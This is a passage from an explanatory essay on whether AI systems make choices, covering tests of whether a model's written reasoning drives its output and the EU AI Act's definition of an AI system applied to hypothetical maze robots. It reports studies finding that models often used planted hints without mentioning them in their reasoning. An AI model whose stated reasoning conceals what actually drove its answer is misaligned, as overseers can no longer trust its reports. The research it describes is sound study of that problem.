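Still, unlike a message on the fixed-rule robot's display, the sentence can affect the turn, because the network takes it as input before producing the command to turn. A researcher can test whether it does by changing the sentence to say that the eastern corridor is the dead end and letting the model continue. If the model still goes east, the written reason probably did not determine the turn.

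Lanham and colleagues (2023) made changes of this kind, cutting a model's written reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. The final answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Newer models may behave differently, but finding out requires the same kind of test.

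A missing or misleading explanation doesn't prove that the network made no comparison. It could have predicted outcomes in its activations without writing them down, as the Sokoban networks appear to do in part. People also give wrong reasons for choices they really made.

### A line in law

The European Union had to draw the boundary at least roughly, because its AI Act applies to "AI systems" and companies need to know whether they sell one. Breaking the Act's prohibitions can cost a company up to 7 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), which also criticises the Act's definition of an AI system for leaving many questions unanswered.

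Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat the capacity to infer as essential. They exclude basic data processing, in which a system follows fixed rules written by people and uses no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage.

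The fixed-rule robot therefore appears to fall outside the definition, and the random and alternating robots probably do too. The backtracking robot does too, because the guidelines count trial-and-error strategies among the "classical heuristics" they exclude. The robot that learns from rewards is more likely to count as an AI system, because the guidelines list reinforcement learning as an AI technique. But they also exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, and a robot that only averaged its rewards for two turns might be such a system.

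The planning robot is harder to classify. The guidelines list searching among the techniques an AI system can use to infer from a symbolic representation of its task, which is a fairly good description of a program that follows routes on a map. Yet their example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that uses minimax. The program looks ahead through its possible moves, assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and picks the move that leaves it in the best position. It compares outcomes at least as thoroughly as the planning robot does. The European Commission says that no automatic list can settle which systems count, that each system needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

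The law counts a spam filter that learned from labelled emails as an AI system, even though it only sorts messages, but excludes the chess program, which looks ahead. The law is separating technologies here, and its distinction doesn't match the one between reacting and comparing outcomes.

The guidelines do use the word "choices" once in this connection, describing decisions as "conclusions or choices made by a system". They don't define what makes an output a choice, and the Act doesn't need to. One of its aims is to protect people's fundamental rights, and a job applicant whom an automated system unfairly rejects has the same complaint whether or not the system chose to reject them.
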